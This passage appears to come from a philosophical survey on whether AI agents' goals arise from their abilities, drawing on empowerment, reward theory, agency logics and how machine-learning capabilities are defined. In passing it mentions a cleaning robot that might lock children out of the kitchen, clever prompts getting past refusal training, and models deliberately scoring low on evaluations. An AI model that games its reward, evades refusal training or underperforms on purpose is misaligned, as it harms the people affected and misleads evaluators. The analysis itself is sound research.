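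Within 500,000 training attempts, the MAGELLAN agent reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four categories of possible goals. An agent that tracked each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals not seen in training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking. An agent given groups of goals made by experts, including one for all the impossible goals, learned faster than MAGELLAN. Gaven and colleagues warn against generalising from a small model in a controlled game to real-world settings.

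The agent's changing abilities determined which goals it practised and when, but the researchers had written the list of goals and the test for whether the agent had achieved each one. They used learning progress as a means to their own purpose, which was to maximise the average success rate over the whole list.

Sometimes the agent could not use its abilities to choose a goal. In one test, the agent had mastered grasping and growing plants and was making no measurable progress on anything else. It then had to find its next goal by random sampling, where fewer than one in a hundred draws produces a goal that involves growing an animal.

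### Counting options

Two-step empowerment ranks the cells of the grid by how many cells the agent can reach from each. Economists have asked whether counting is a good way to rank sets of options when they know nothing about the preferences of the person choosing. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets that contain a single option offer equal freedom (anonymity).
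- Two options offer more freedom than either one of them alone (strict monotonicity).
- Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank (independence).

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is by number of options. Suppose one commuter can take the train or the bus, and another can take a car or a bicycle. By anonymity, {train} equals {car}. Adding the bus to both gives {train, bus} = {car, bus}. By anonymity again, {bus} equals {bicycle}, and adding the car to both gives {car, bus} = {car, bicycle}. So the two commuters are equally free. The same method shows that larger sets of equal size rank equally, and strict monotonicity puts a set with more options above a set with fewer.

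*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) traces the result mainly to anonymity. Weakening the other two axioms only adds rules that count options up to some limit, or that treat all sets as equal. Anonymity is a strange assumption about a person, who normally cares a great deal which single option she has, but it is natural for an agent with no goals, which has no basis for preferring one single option to another. An agent that takes all its goals from its abilities therefore has little choice but to count its options, or to do something close to it.

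The economist Amartya Sen objects that counting options ignores whether they are worth having. He had already argued in a 1987 lecture, *Freedom of Choice*, that any overall measure of a person's capabilities has to weight them, and that the weighting is an unavoidable value judgement. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) credits his work in the following years with starting a large literature on ranking sets of options by how much people value them.

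The objection applies to empowerment too. An agent that maximises empowerment will stand at the centre of the grid even if the centre is a flower bed. Empowerment does capture some harms, since a destroyed agent has no options left, and Salge and colleagues say that maximising empowerment provides a natural aversion to death. But it misses harms that leave the agent's own options intact.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of Sen's point for an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment. Suppose the person has one of four possible goals, and the assistant can offer one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, each of which achieves one of the goals, and gives the person 2 bits of empowerment. The second has 1,024 settings for the colour of the wallpaper, which the person doesn't care about, but the assistant will offer it because it gives 10 bits. There is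 no limit to how large this mistake can be. The researchers also compared empowerment with a measure of how likely people are to achieve their goals, using random simulated environments that ruled out cases this extreme. The two measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time.

To avoid the mistake, the assistant needs a list of goals that the person might have. Economists have a similar approach, which Foster calls effective freedom. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if, for every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. If the person might have any preference at all, one set ranks above another only when it contains everything in the other. If we also treat all preferences as equally likely and average over them, we can end up counting options again.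 Theorems about power-seeking in AI also cover many possible goals at once. Counting options may be reasonable for someone who has no idea what they will want, but people are seldom that ignorant, and the designer of an AI system usually isn't either.

Weighting an agent's options by its goals does not work if those goals came from its options. Costella gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until a new government bans medical education and he comes to prefer farming. Judging by his new preferences, he has lost nothing of value. Most political philosophers think the ban has made him less free, and Costella argues that a ranking based on preferences can agree with them if it counts the value of being able to express oneself by rejecting options. An agent whose goals were its reachable outcomes would always be in Bob's position, because whenever it lost an ability,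 it would also lose the corresponding goal.

### The objective behind the goals

The grid agent's abilities explain why maximising empowerment takes it to the centre, but not why it maximises empowerment. An agent with the same moves, sensors and starting corner could minimise empowerment instead, and it would stay in the corner. Pattanaik and Xu similarly had to assume that more options are better (strict monotonicity) because, as Foster notes, their other assumptions would also allow a ranking in which fewer options are better.

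A defender of the capability-first view can reply that "maximise empowerment" is not a goal in the ordinary sense, because it specifies no outcome in the world. It doesn't mention the centre of the grid, just as "maximise learning progress" doesn't mention stacking blocks. The person who wrote the empowerment program may never have seen the grid, and the same program would send an agent to different places in different worlds.

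This reply is partly right. A designer can build an agent without naming its goals in advance, unlike the planning researcher, who writes down G. The designer may not even be able to predict those goals. Two agents with the same objective can pursue quite different things because their abilities differ. In this sense, goals can come from capabilities.

However, an objective can be a goal without specifying a particular outcome. Someone who wants the cheapest flight to Rome has a goal, even though she doesn't yet know which flight it is. For a given agent on a given grid, empowerment assigns a value to every state. These values rank the outcomes, and the agent uses the ranking to choose its actions.

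We can also test these agents as psychologists test rats, by changing the facts. If someone built walls on three sides of the centre cell, the agent could reach fewer cells from there and would go somewhere else, because it was going to the centre only as a means to high empowerment. Similarly, once the robot can stack blocks reliably, it has no further reason to stack them for learning progress, however useful a stack might be. The goals that these agents take from their abilities are sub-goals of an objective that comes from the designer.

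Salge and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They say the work so far does not settle whether this is true. If it is, an animal can have a drive to keep its options open without a programmer. But on their account, the drive exists because keeping options open was a good proxy for survival and reproduction, so it would come from natural selection rather than from the animal's abilities alone.

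## The goal-first case: goals as what organises and explains ability

A goal-first theorist would expect that a designer or natural selection had shaped any agent that tries to keep its options open. On this view, an agent does not use an ability just because it has it. To understand why it uses one ability and not another, we have to know what it wants.

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave a classic version of this argument in a 1963 article, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". For Davidson, a person's reason for an action consists of an attitude in favour of some outcome and a belief that the action will help bring it about. In his example, a man flips a switch, which lights the room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about that somebody is home. The man wants light and believes that the switch will provide it, which explains why he flips it. He is able to alert the prowler, and he does,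 but this is not his goal. So even an outcome that an agent brings about need not be one of its goals.

Davidson also argued that reasons cause actions. Someone can have a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. Davidson thought a reason is the one they acted on because it caused the action.

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting behaviour. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes it as treating an entity as if it were a rational agent whose beliefs and desires governed its choices. A chess program playing White has 20 legal first moves, and we can't tell from a list of them which one it will play. But if we assume that it wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen, without knowing anything about its code. If its owner has set it to let a child win, it may leave the queen alone, although it has the same legal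 moves and the same skill.

These predictions also depend on ability. A weak chess program whose goal is to win will miss a checkmate eight moves away, which nobody could predict from its goal alone. Dennett's stance is also an awkward foundation for the goal-first view, because he holds that having beliefs and desires amounts to being a system that this strategy reliably predicts. On this account, a desire is more like a pattern in behaviour than a separate cause of it.

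### Measuring ability by success at goals

Some formal definitions of intelligence build goals into the measurement of ability. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Each environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The intelligence of an agent π is

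Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights strongly favour generalists. Suppose chess takes 100 bits to describe, and a chess computer earns the full reward of 1 at chess and 0 everywhere else. Its score is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). A crude learner that earns only 0.01 in a single 10-bit environment scores about 0.00001, which is far more. Legg and Hutter therefore rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off.

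One of their own examples shows how much the measure depends on goals. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing "one" earns 50 cents a round on average, while always guessing "zero" earns 25 cents. If the game instead pays a dollar for each wrong guess, always guessing "one" still earns 50 cents, but always guessing "zero" earns 75. The player who always guesses "one" goes from the best available performance to the worst without any change in what he does or knows.

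Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but they argue that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their argument concerns how intelligence can be observed, and leaves open whether an ability needs a goal to exist.

The measure also assumes that the agent wants the reward. An agent that understood every environment perfectly but tried to minimise its reward would score lower than one that acted at random. Legg and Hutter leave such agents out when they describe the random agent as the least intelligent. An agent with a low score may therefore be unable to get the reward, or it may be trying to get something else.

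Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects this justification. K is also impossible to compute exactly, so testing a real system requires approximating it. Neither problem affects the role of goals in the definition, which would still average success at obtaining reward if the weights were different.

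### Abilities that serve a reward

Goals might also explain why an agent has its abilities. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember where they are. It also benefits from misleading other squirrels about the hiding places, which takes some social intelligence. Similarly, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and pick them up. It may even need language to predict a mess from a conversation, and social skill to persuade children to make less mess.

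A list of an animal's abilities would include distinguishing crocodiles from logs. Silver and colleagues point out that a goal also explains why the animal has this ability, since it would otherwise get eaten. Their best evidence from AI is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, although nobody had set these as separate objectives. It learned quite different skills in chess with the same method.

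TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complains that Silver and colleagues repeatedly assert that reward is enough instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism has some merit. For almost any ability, one can think of a reward that it would help to maximise, but this does not show that maximising the reward produced the ability.

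The robot example also doesn't show that the robot would learn the abilities that would be useful to it. A robot rewarded for cleanliness might find it easier to lock the children out of the kitchen than to learn to talk to them. Silver and colleagues' claim is a conjecture about powerful learners in rich environments. They concede that they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner needs, and that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

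Language models complicate the goal-first case. They acquired many of their abilities by learning to predict text that people had written, and developers then added reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward. Silver and colleagues had argued that imitating human data cannot be enough for an intelligence that pursues non-human goals in non-human environments. The success of language models does not refute that, but it does show that a system can gain broad abilities without first pursuing a reward in the world. One could reply that accurate prediction is itself a kind of reward. That would preserve the hypothesis by making it cover any training method that scores performance, which is the vagueness that TechTalks objected to.

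Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives little help to someone who wants to derive goals from abilities. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects may need to navigate, understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually build a corporation. An agent that collects shells would need nearly all of the same skills. If we found an AI system that could do these things, we couldn't tell which of the two it was. (The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, is a more general claim of this kind.)

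This also limits what the goal explains. The pebble reward explains why the agent can recognise round pebbles, but it doesn't explain much about why the agent can navigate, since many other rewards would have had the same effect. The reward also doesn't show that the agent itself has pebbles as a goal. Training by reward can select for an ability as natural selection does, and the squirrel buries nuts without thinking about its reproductive success.

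### Which goals a reward can express

*Reward is enough* relies on rewards being able to represent a wide range of goals. The reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated in 2004, is the stronger claim that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

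Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out that dependence exactly. They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, or between lotteries over histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can express the goal if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

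- Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent (completeness).
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C (transitivity).
- Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, does not change which of them it prefers (independence).
- If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
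- Adding the same step t to the beginning of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t (temporal γ-indifference).

When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step. With only the first four axioms, one can still define a reward, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

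Some ordinary goals violate these axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average delay to 10 minutes or less. Plan A earns €20 a trip with a delay of 10 minutes, and plan B earns €30 with a delay of 20 minutes. The company prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Plan C earns €10 and is always on time. If the company uses C for half its trips and A for the rest, it earns €15 a trip with an average delay of 5 minutes. If it uses B instead of A for that second half, it earns €20 with an average delay of 10 minutes, which is within the limit. The company therefore prefers the mixture that contains B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure.

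The fifth axiom rules out some goals that concern a pattern of behaviour. Suppose a security guard must patrol one side of the first floor and the opposite side of the second. If he went left on the first floor, he should earn more for going right on the second, and if he went right, he should earn more for going left. A reward that depends only on his latest step cannot meet both conditions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identified tasks of this type and gave efficient algorithms for deciding whether such a reward can express a given task. The guard's problem is easily solved by letting the reward also depend on which side he patrolled on the first floor.

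Completeness raises a deeper difficulty, because someone torn between justice and mercy may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals without this sort of incomparability. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, contrasts a single number with vector rewards, which keep a separate score for each objective. Separate scores make it unnecessary to decide in advance how to weigh justice against mercy, but an agent that can't satisfy both will still need some way to choose.

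These limits apply to rewards, and the goal-first view is compatible with them because it doesn't require every goal to be a reward. Bowling and colleagues' definition of goals matters more for that view. They define goals as preferences over histories, without reference to the environment, which only restricts the histories that can occur. An agent can therefore lose an ability and keep the goal. For example, if the payment assistant loses the ability to edit the payee list, its ranking of the histories in which strangers receive money stays the same.

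The definition still depends partly on capabilities, because histories contain the agent's actions and the set of possible actions is fixed from the start. If the assistant gains a new type of action, its old preferences do not cover any history that includes that action. Bowling and colleagues also give a version in which the preferences belong to a designer and concern only what the designer observes. A designer who looks only at bank statements can rank them without knowing what actions the assistant can take.

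### Changing a goal while control stays fixed

Boolean games make the separation between goals and abilities especially clear. *Equilibrium Refinement through Negotiation in Binary Voting* (2014) credits them to Paul Harrenstein and colleagues in 2001. *Boolean Observation Games* (2022) defines a Boolean game as a set of players N in which each player i controls a set of true-or-false variables Pᵢ and has a goal γᵢ. The goal is a logical formula that may include variables controlled by other players. A player gets 1 if its formula is true and 0 otherwise. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own variables.

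Suppose a buyer controls p, which is true if she pays, and a supplier controls q, which is true if he ships the goods. They choose at the same time. The buyer's goal is p ↔ q, meaning she wants to pay if and only if he ships. The cases below show what happens under three different goals for the supplier.

| Supplier's goal | Formula | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Clear out the warehouse | q | She pays and he ships |
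| Get paid without shipping | p ∧ ¬q | She doesn't pay and he doesn't ship |
| Do the opposite of what she does | p ↔ ¬q | Each chooses at random, with equal odds |

In the first case, the supplier ships whatever the buyer does, so she pays. In the second, an outcome in which she pays and he ships would not last, because he would do better by keeping the goods. If he kept them, she would do better by not paying, and he would then gain nothing by shipping. The third case is the children's game of matching pennies. *EGuaranteeNash for Boolean Games is NEXP-Hard* (2013) notes that its only equilibrium has both players choosing at random.

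Only the supplier's goal changed between these cases, while everyone's abilities stayed the same. That change also altered what the buyer did. A model that listed only who controls what would have made the same prediction in each case, or more likely none.

The buyer's success also depends on someone else's goal. *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) counts an agent as objectively able to bring something about if it has a strategy that ensures the result no matter what others do. The buyer achieves her goal in the first two cases, but by this standard she is never able to achieve it, because she has to choose without knowing whether the supplier will ship.

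However, changing who controls a variable while keeping both goals fixed also changes the prediction. Suppose the supplier wants to get paid without shipping, and the buyer gives him control of p by authorising a direct debit. He will now take the money and keep the goods. Boolean games therefore show that a prediction needs both goals and control, but they give no reason to treat either as more basic.

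A goal formula may not capture everything a player cares about. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (2023) also gives each player a cost for every outcome. If two outcomes both satisfy a player's formula, the player can still have a reason to choose the one with the lower cost.

### Abilities as a filter on wishes

Some logics of agency start with what the agent wants, then use its abilities, or its beliefs about them, to determine which of those wants it will pursue.

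Many of these logics draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that explaining how people make decisions requires intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Intentions are commitments that resist reconsideration. As Meyer and colleagues explain, someone who intends to give a lecture in Amsterdam tomorrow does more than wish for it. She cancels other plans and packs her laptop. Logics of belief, desire and intention, or BDI logics, are attempts to make such ideas precise.

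Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built one of the first formal theories of intention. Meyer and colleagues set out a simplified version. An agent has an achievement goal if it prefers that something eventually be true and believes that this is currently false. The goal is persistent if the agent will keep it until it believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. The agent has an intention if it also believes it can succeed through its own action.

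These steps start from a preference already limited to outcomes the agent believes are possible, but that belief does not create the preference. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013) gives the example of Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who believes he can defend his seat, run for the Senate or retire. Retiring would be the easiest, but he doesn't seriously consider it.

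KARO, a logic that researchers in Utrecht developed in the 1990s, uses actual abilities as well as beliefs. In *Formalising Motivational Attitudes of Agents Using the KARO Framework*, van Linder, Meyer and van der Hoek treat wishes as the most basic motivation. A wish becomes a goal only if it is not yet fulfilled, the agent can fulfil it, and the agent selects it. Fulfilling it requires both the ability to perform a suitable action and the opportunity to perform it with the right result. If the agent knows that an action meets these conditions for one of its goals, it may commit itself to that action.

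Imagine a gardener who wishes for a mown lawn, a dry weekend and ripe tomatoes in March. The lawn is already mown and she can't control the weather, so neither is a goal. She can't grow the tomatoes without a greenhouse, so they aren't a goal either. If she buys a heated greenhouse, growing them becomes possible, and she may choose it as a goal. She could also grow orchids in the greenhouse, but she has never wanted orchids, so growing them doesn't become a goal.

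In KARO, therefore, Spera's claim that new goals appear when a new tool becomes available holds only in a limited sense. A new ability can turn a wish into a possible goal, but the wish must already exist. Half of the definitional claim also holds in KARO, since every goal must be something the agent can achieve. The other half does not, because the orchids are achievable but are not a goal.

Accepting even that half has an implausible consequence. In KARO, someone who trains for a marathon she will never be able to finish has only a wish to finish it, not a goal, even though that wish determines what she eats and how she spends her mornings. Cohen and Levesque's definition handles her case better, because it lets her intend to finish as long as she believes she can. Her goals are limited by what she thinks she can do, which a list of her actual abilities would not reveal.

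Intentions also differ in structure from a capability closure. Meyer and colleagues discuss a patient who intends to go to the dentist and believes that the visit will cause pain. She doesn't thereby intend to be in pain, and Cohen and Levesque designed their logic so that this conclusion does not follow. But if a closure contains the visit, and there is a rule that the visit leads to pain, it must also contain the pain. This is correct for a list of what can happen, but it makes the closure a poor list of intentions.

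van Linder and colleagues face a version of this problem with wishes, which in their logic extend to all their logical consequences. The requirement that the agent select its goals stops the goals from spreading in the same way. It does this by adding a set of choices to the model, and nothing in the agent's abilities determines what those choices are.

### Ability without goals of its own

If an agent's wants and abilities are separate parts of a model, it may be possible to build a system that has only the abilities. A route planner already comes close. It works out how to get from a starting point to a destination, but it has no wants of its own, and the person who types in the destination supplies the goal.

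Some researchers want to build much more capable systems along these lines, largely for safety. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, without needing a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would develop theories to explain data and answer questions about the world, with explicit estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act to pursue its own aims.

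Such systems seem to support the goal-first view, because they would be able to do a great deal but would have no goal until somebody provided one. That would count against the claim that abilities produce goals. But the more ambitious systems are still only proposals, and it might be hard to train a system to plan well in general without also giving it some tendency to steer towards particular results. Its plans could then serve that tendency as well as the user's request.

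But if these proposals succeed, they will also be a problem for anyone who thinks that abilities depend on the agent's own goals. The route planner is good at finding routes, though it had no goal that could have organised this ability. A goal-first theorist can fairly reply that the programmers had one, and that we judge the planner by whether it gets its users where they want to go. But this makes the planner's ability relative to other people's goals without giving the planner any of its own.

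Goals can also exist without the matching abilities. A patient who left instructions about her treatment before falling into a coma can do nothing to pursue them, but a doctor can still carry them out. Since either can be present without the other, these cases are better evidence that goals and abilities are independent than that goals come first.

A short program could combine them by getting the next turn from the route planner, steering a car accordingly and repeating this until the car arrives. The car would avoid roadworks, recover from wrong turns and generally behave as though it wanted to reach the address. The planner would be unchanged, and the address would still come from whoever typed it in.

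## Whether an ability can be defined without mentioning what the agent tries to do

A route planner can find a route to Rome even if nobody has ever asked it for one. "Can" here naturally means that the planner would find the route if someone asked. Philosophers have long given a similar account of people, on which a person can do whatever she would succeed in doing if she tried. If this is what ability means, the capability-first view seems circular. Trying to do something looks a lot like having it as a goal, so the definition of capabilities would already include the goals that are supposed to be derived from them.

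### Succeeding if one tried

According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conditional analysis, S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748 and fits most ordinary cases. It also distinguishes ability from mere possibility. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard but announces that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. She might hit it, but few people would agree that she is able to. It is similarly doubtful that she would hit it if she tried.

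There are counterexamples in both directions. In 1968 the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets, to which he has a pathological aversion. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, but the aversion stops him from choosing to, so he is not able to take one. Similarly, a woman in a coma cannot walk, but she would walk if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try.

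Conversely, a person may have an ability even when it is false that he would succeed if he tried. A good golfer may try an easy putt and miss, but he surely had the ability to make it. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and do it oddly.

The missed putt is the easiest of these cases to handle. Romy Jaster's "success view" requires only that the agent succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. A golfer who sinks 95 such putts out of 100 has the ability, even though he missed this one. But the view does not obviously help with the sweets, since Lehrer would succeed in any situation in which he intended to take one.

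Mandelkern and his co-authors instead propose that someone can do A if some action is practically available to her and, if she tried that action, she would do A. The man can breathe normally because he could get on with some work, and he would then breathe normally without thinking about it. If a freak gust blows a golfer's ball off course, he may still have been able to make the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed further to the right. Taking a red sweet is not practically available to Lehrer, so he is not able to take one.

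The account now depends heavily on which actions count as available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it does not explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer. Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to clarify the notion of ability, not reduce it to something else. As a rough guide, they suggest that an action is available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing or avoiding A.

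So the account does mention a goal, but whoever claims "she can do A" chose A as the goal, and the agent may never have thought about it.

### What trying means for a machine-learning model

It is less clear what it would mean for a language model to try. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin give an answer in *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They think most machine-learning researchers implicitly use a simpler definition, on which a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some conditions, such as when given a suitable prompt. This definition rightly counts a model as having a capability even if only some prompts bring it out.

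This definition also counts accidental successes. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as how many words the sentences shared. It did worse on examples that researchers designed to make the shortcuts fail.

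Harding and Sharadin therefore add a version of the conditional analysis. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. They call this directedness "trying" for convenience, and say their account doesn't depend on whether it really is trying.

Under one proposed test, an output is directed at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. If someone changes 23 to 24 in a sum that equals 57, a model that is adding should answer 58, while a model that is obeying an instruction to answer 57 will still answer 57. A model that answers 67 to the original question and 68 to the new one, however the questions are worded, seems to be trying to add but making a mistake.

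An evaluator gives the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and counts the successes among the rest. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions.

Harding and Sharadin's test, like moving the water in the rat's maze, changes the facts and checks for a matching change in behaviour, but it is much easier to pass. A pocket calculator gives a different answer when the numbers change and the same answer for 23 + 34 and 34 + 23, so it tries to add in their sense. Yet it does not prefer any outcome to another, and if one of its keys broke, it would not look for another way to get the sum. Trying, as their definition uses it, therefore requires much less than having a goal.

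The test has limits, several of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. It can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every circumstance. For some narrow tasks, every change to the input is relevant, so there is nothing to hold constant. They suggest researchers may need to look at a model's internal workings in such cases.

Lehrer's aversion also has a counterpart in AI. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests. According to Harding and Sharadin, this mostly changes how often a model tries to produce, say, hate speech, and not whether it would succeed if it tried. That explains why a clever prompt can often get past the training. But if the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, we would probably say that the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

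Harding and Sharadin say they could handle this case by borrowing the idea of available actions. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. This seems reasonable, but the definition would no longer fully separate capability from propensity, because what a model is likely to do is a matter of its propensities.

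### Starting from options

John Maier's account of ability does not mention trying. *The Agentive Modalities* (Maier 2013) takes options, a notion from decision theory, as basic. In decision theory, one lists what an agent could choose before asking what she prefers. Maier later developed the view in a book. According to Kikkert and Vetter, in *‘Options and Agency’ by John T. Maier*, he holds that options cannot be analysed in simpler terms and that they obey only two general principles. The first is that if doing A is an option for someone, then it is possible that she does A. The second is that if she did A, then doing A was an option for her.

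On this view, an ability is an option or a pattern of options. A tennis player miles from a court still has the general ability to serve, whether or not she wants to, because serving is an option for her in a suitable range of other circumstances.

Maier has a good reason not to treat options as mere possibilities. The philosopher Anthony Kenny pointed out that, given a pack of cards, he could pick a card that was red or black on request, but could not pick a red one on request, or a black one. By contrast, if it is possible that the card will be red or black, then it is possible that it will be red or possible that it will be black. Maier explains this by saying that we control the world only up to a certain level of detail.

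Kikkert and Vetter argue that this explanation conflicts with his second principle. A darts player may have the option of hitting the board without having the option of hitting any particular point on it. But when she hits the board, she hits some exact point, and the second principle implies that hitting that point was an option for her. They also ask why we should explain abilities in terms of options and leave options unexplained, since abilities are not obviously the more mysterious of the two.

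### A safe with a six-digit code

Logicians who study strategic ability also define it without mentioning what the agent tries to do. In alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, an agent can bring about an outcome if it has a strategy that achieves it whatever others do. The buyer in the Boolean game could not meet this standard. The definition applies to any outcome, including one the agent would hate.

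Suppose a burglar is facing a safe whose code is 407291. She doesn't know the code, and the lock allows only one attempt. She can press any keys, so one of her strategies is to enter 407291, which is guaranteed to open the safe. In the basic logic, then, she can open it, and so can anyone else who can reach the keypad, even though a guess has only a one in a million chance of being right.

The conditional analysis does better here, because if she tried to open the safe she would almost certainly fail. Mandelkern and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot of a falling plane and the others ignite the fuel. A passenger who says "I can!" when the crew ask for help will mislead them if she doesn't know which button to press. But a bystander who knew the right button could say that she can turn on the autopilot and just has to press the seventh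 button. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows, and an objective reading, which depends on all the relevant facts.

Logicians capture the subjective reading by adding a record of which situations the agent can't tell apart. The burglar faces a million possible situations, one for each code from 000000 to 999999, and they all look the same to her. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in situations the agent can't distinguish. "Enter the correct code" is not uniform, because it prescribes different keys in situations that look the same to her. "Enter 407291" is uniform, but it works in only one situation out of a million. If ability requires a uniform strategy that works in every situation the agent considers possible, the burglar can't open the safe. If she learns the code, only one situation remains,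 and she can open it.

It is easy to put the knowledge in the wrong place. In the early 2000s, Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge extended the logic so that it could also describe what agents know. One might then say that an agent can open the safe if she knows that she has a strategy for opening it. But the burglar does know this, because she knows that some sequence will work. Writing K for "she knows that" and W(s) for "sequence s opens the safe", the difference is between

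K ∃s W(s), which is true of the burglar, and

∃s K W(s), which is false.

The second formula means that there is a particular sequence that she knows will work. Wojciech Jamroga and van der Hoek, among others, later revised the logic to express this stronger condition.

Whether the burglar can open the safe also depends on the exact outcome we specify. Suppose the lock allows unlimited attempts and each takes her five seconds. Entering every code in order is a uniform strategy that takes at most about 58 days, so she can open the safe within two months but not within a minute. If the lock instead freezes after three wrong codes, her chance of ever opening it is three in a million.

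Most real abilities, including the golfer's, do not guarantee success, so machine-learning researchers usually settle for a probability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks a model has practically no chance of solving from tasks it solves with at least some minimum probability, and leaves an uncertain region between them. The right minimum depends on the purpose. A firm might want a payment assistant to succeed 999 times in 1,000, while Harding and Sharadin note that we may be concerned if a model produces hate speech in any situation at all. The owner of the safe has a similar reason to use the objective reading, since the burglar might find the code on a sticky note. A closure meant to bound what she might do should therefore probably include the open safe.

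The example also shows why the conditional analysis is appealing. "If she tried to open the safe" specifies an outcome and also brings in her knowledge, because people who try to do something act on what they know. The logics with uniform strategies represent the outcome and the knowledge separately, without requiring the agent to want the safe open. A security guard who has memorised the code can open the safe even if he has no wish to.

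### Scores mix ability with effort

If someone ordered the guard to open the safe, he could enter wrong codes on purpose. An observer who saw only the keypad couldn't tell him from the burglar. People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem, because a low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that it was doing something other than the task.

If we ignore accidental successes, a model's score is the share of questions on which it tries, multiplied by its success rate when it tries. Suppose two models each answer 54 questions out of 100 correctly. The first tried on 60 questions, so its success rate when trying is 90%. The second tried on 90, so its rate is 60%. Harding and Sharadin's method would rate the first model as more capable, although the scores are the same. This is fair only if the questions the first model didn't try were not much harder than the rest, and Harding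 and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

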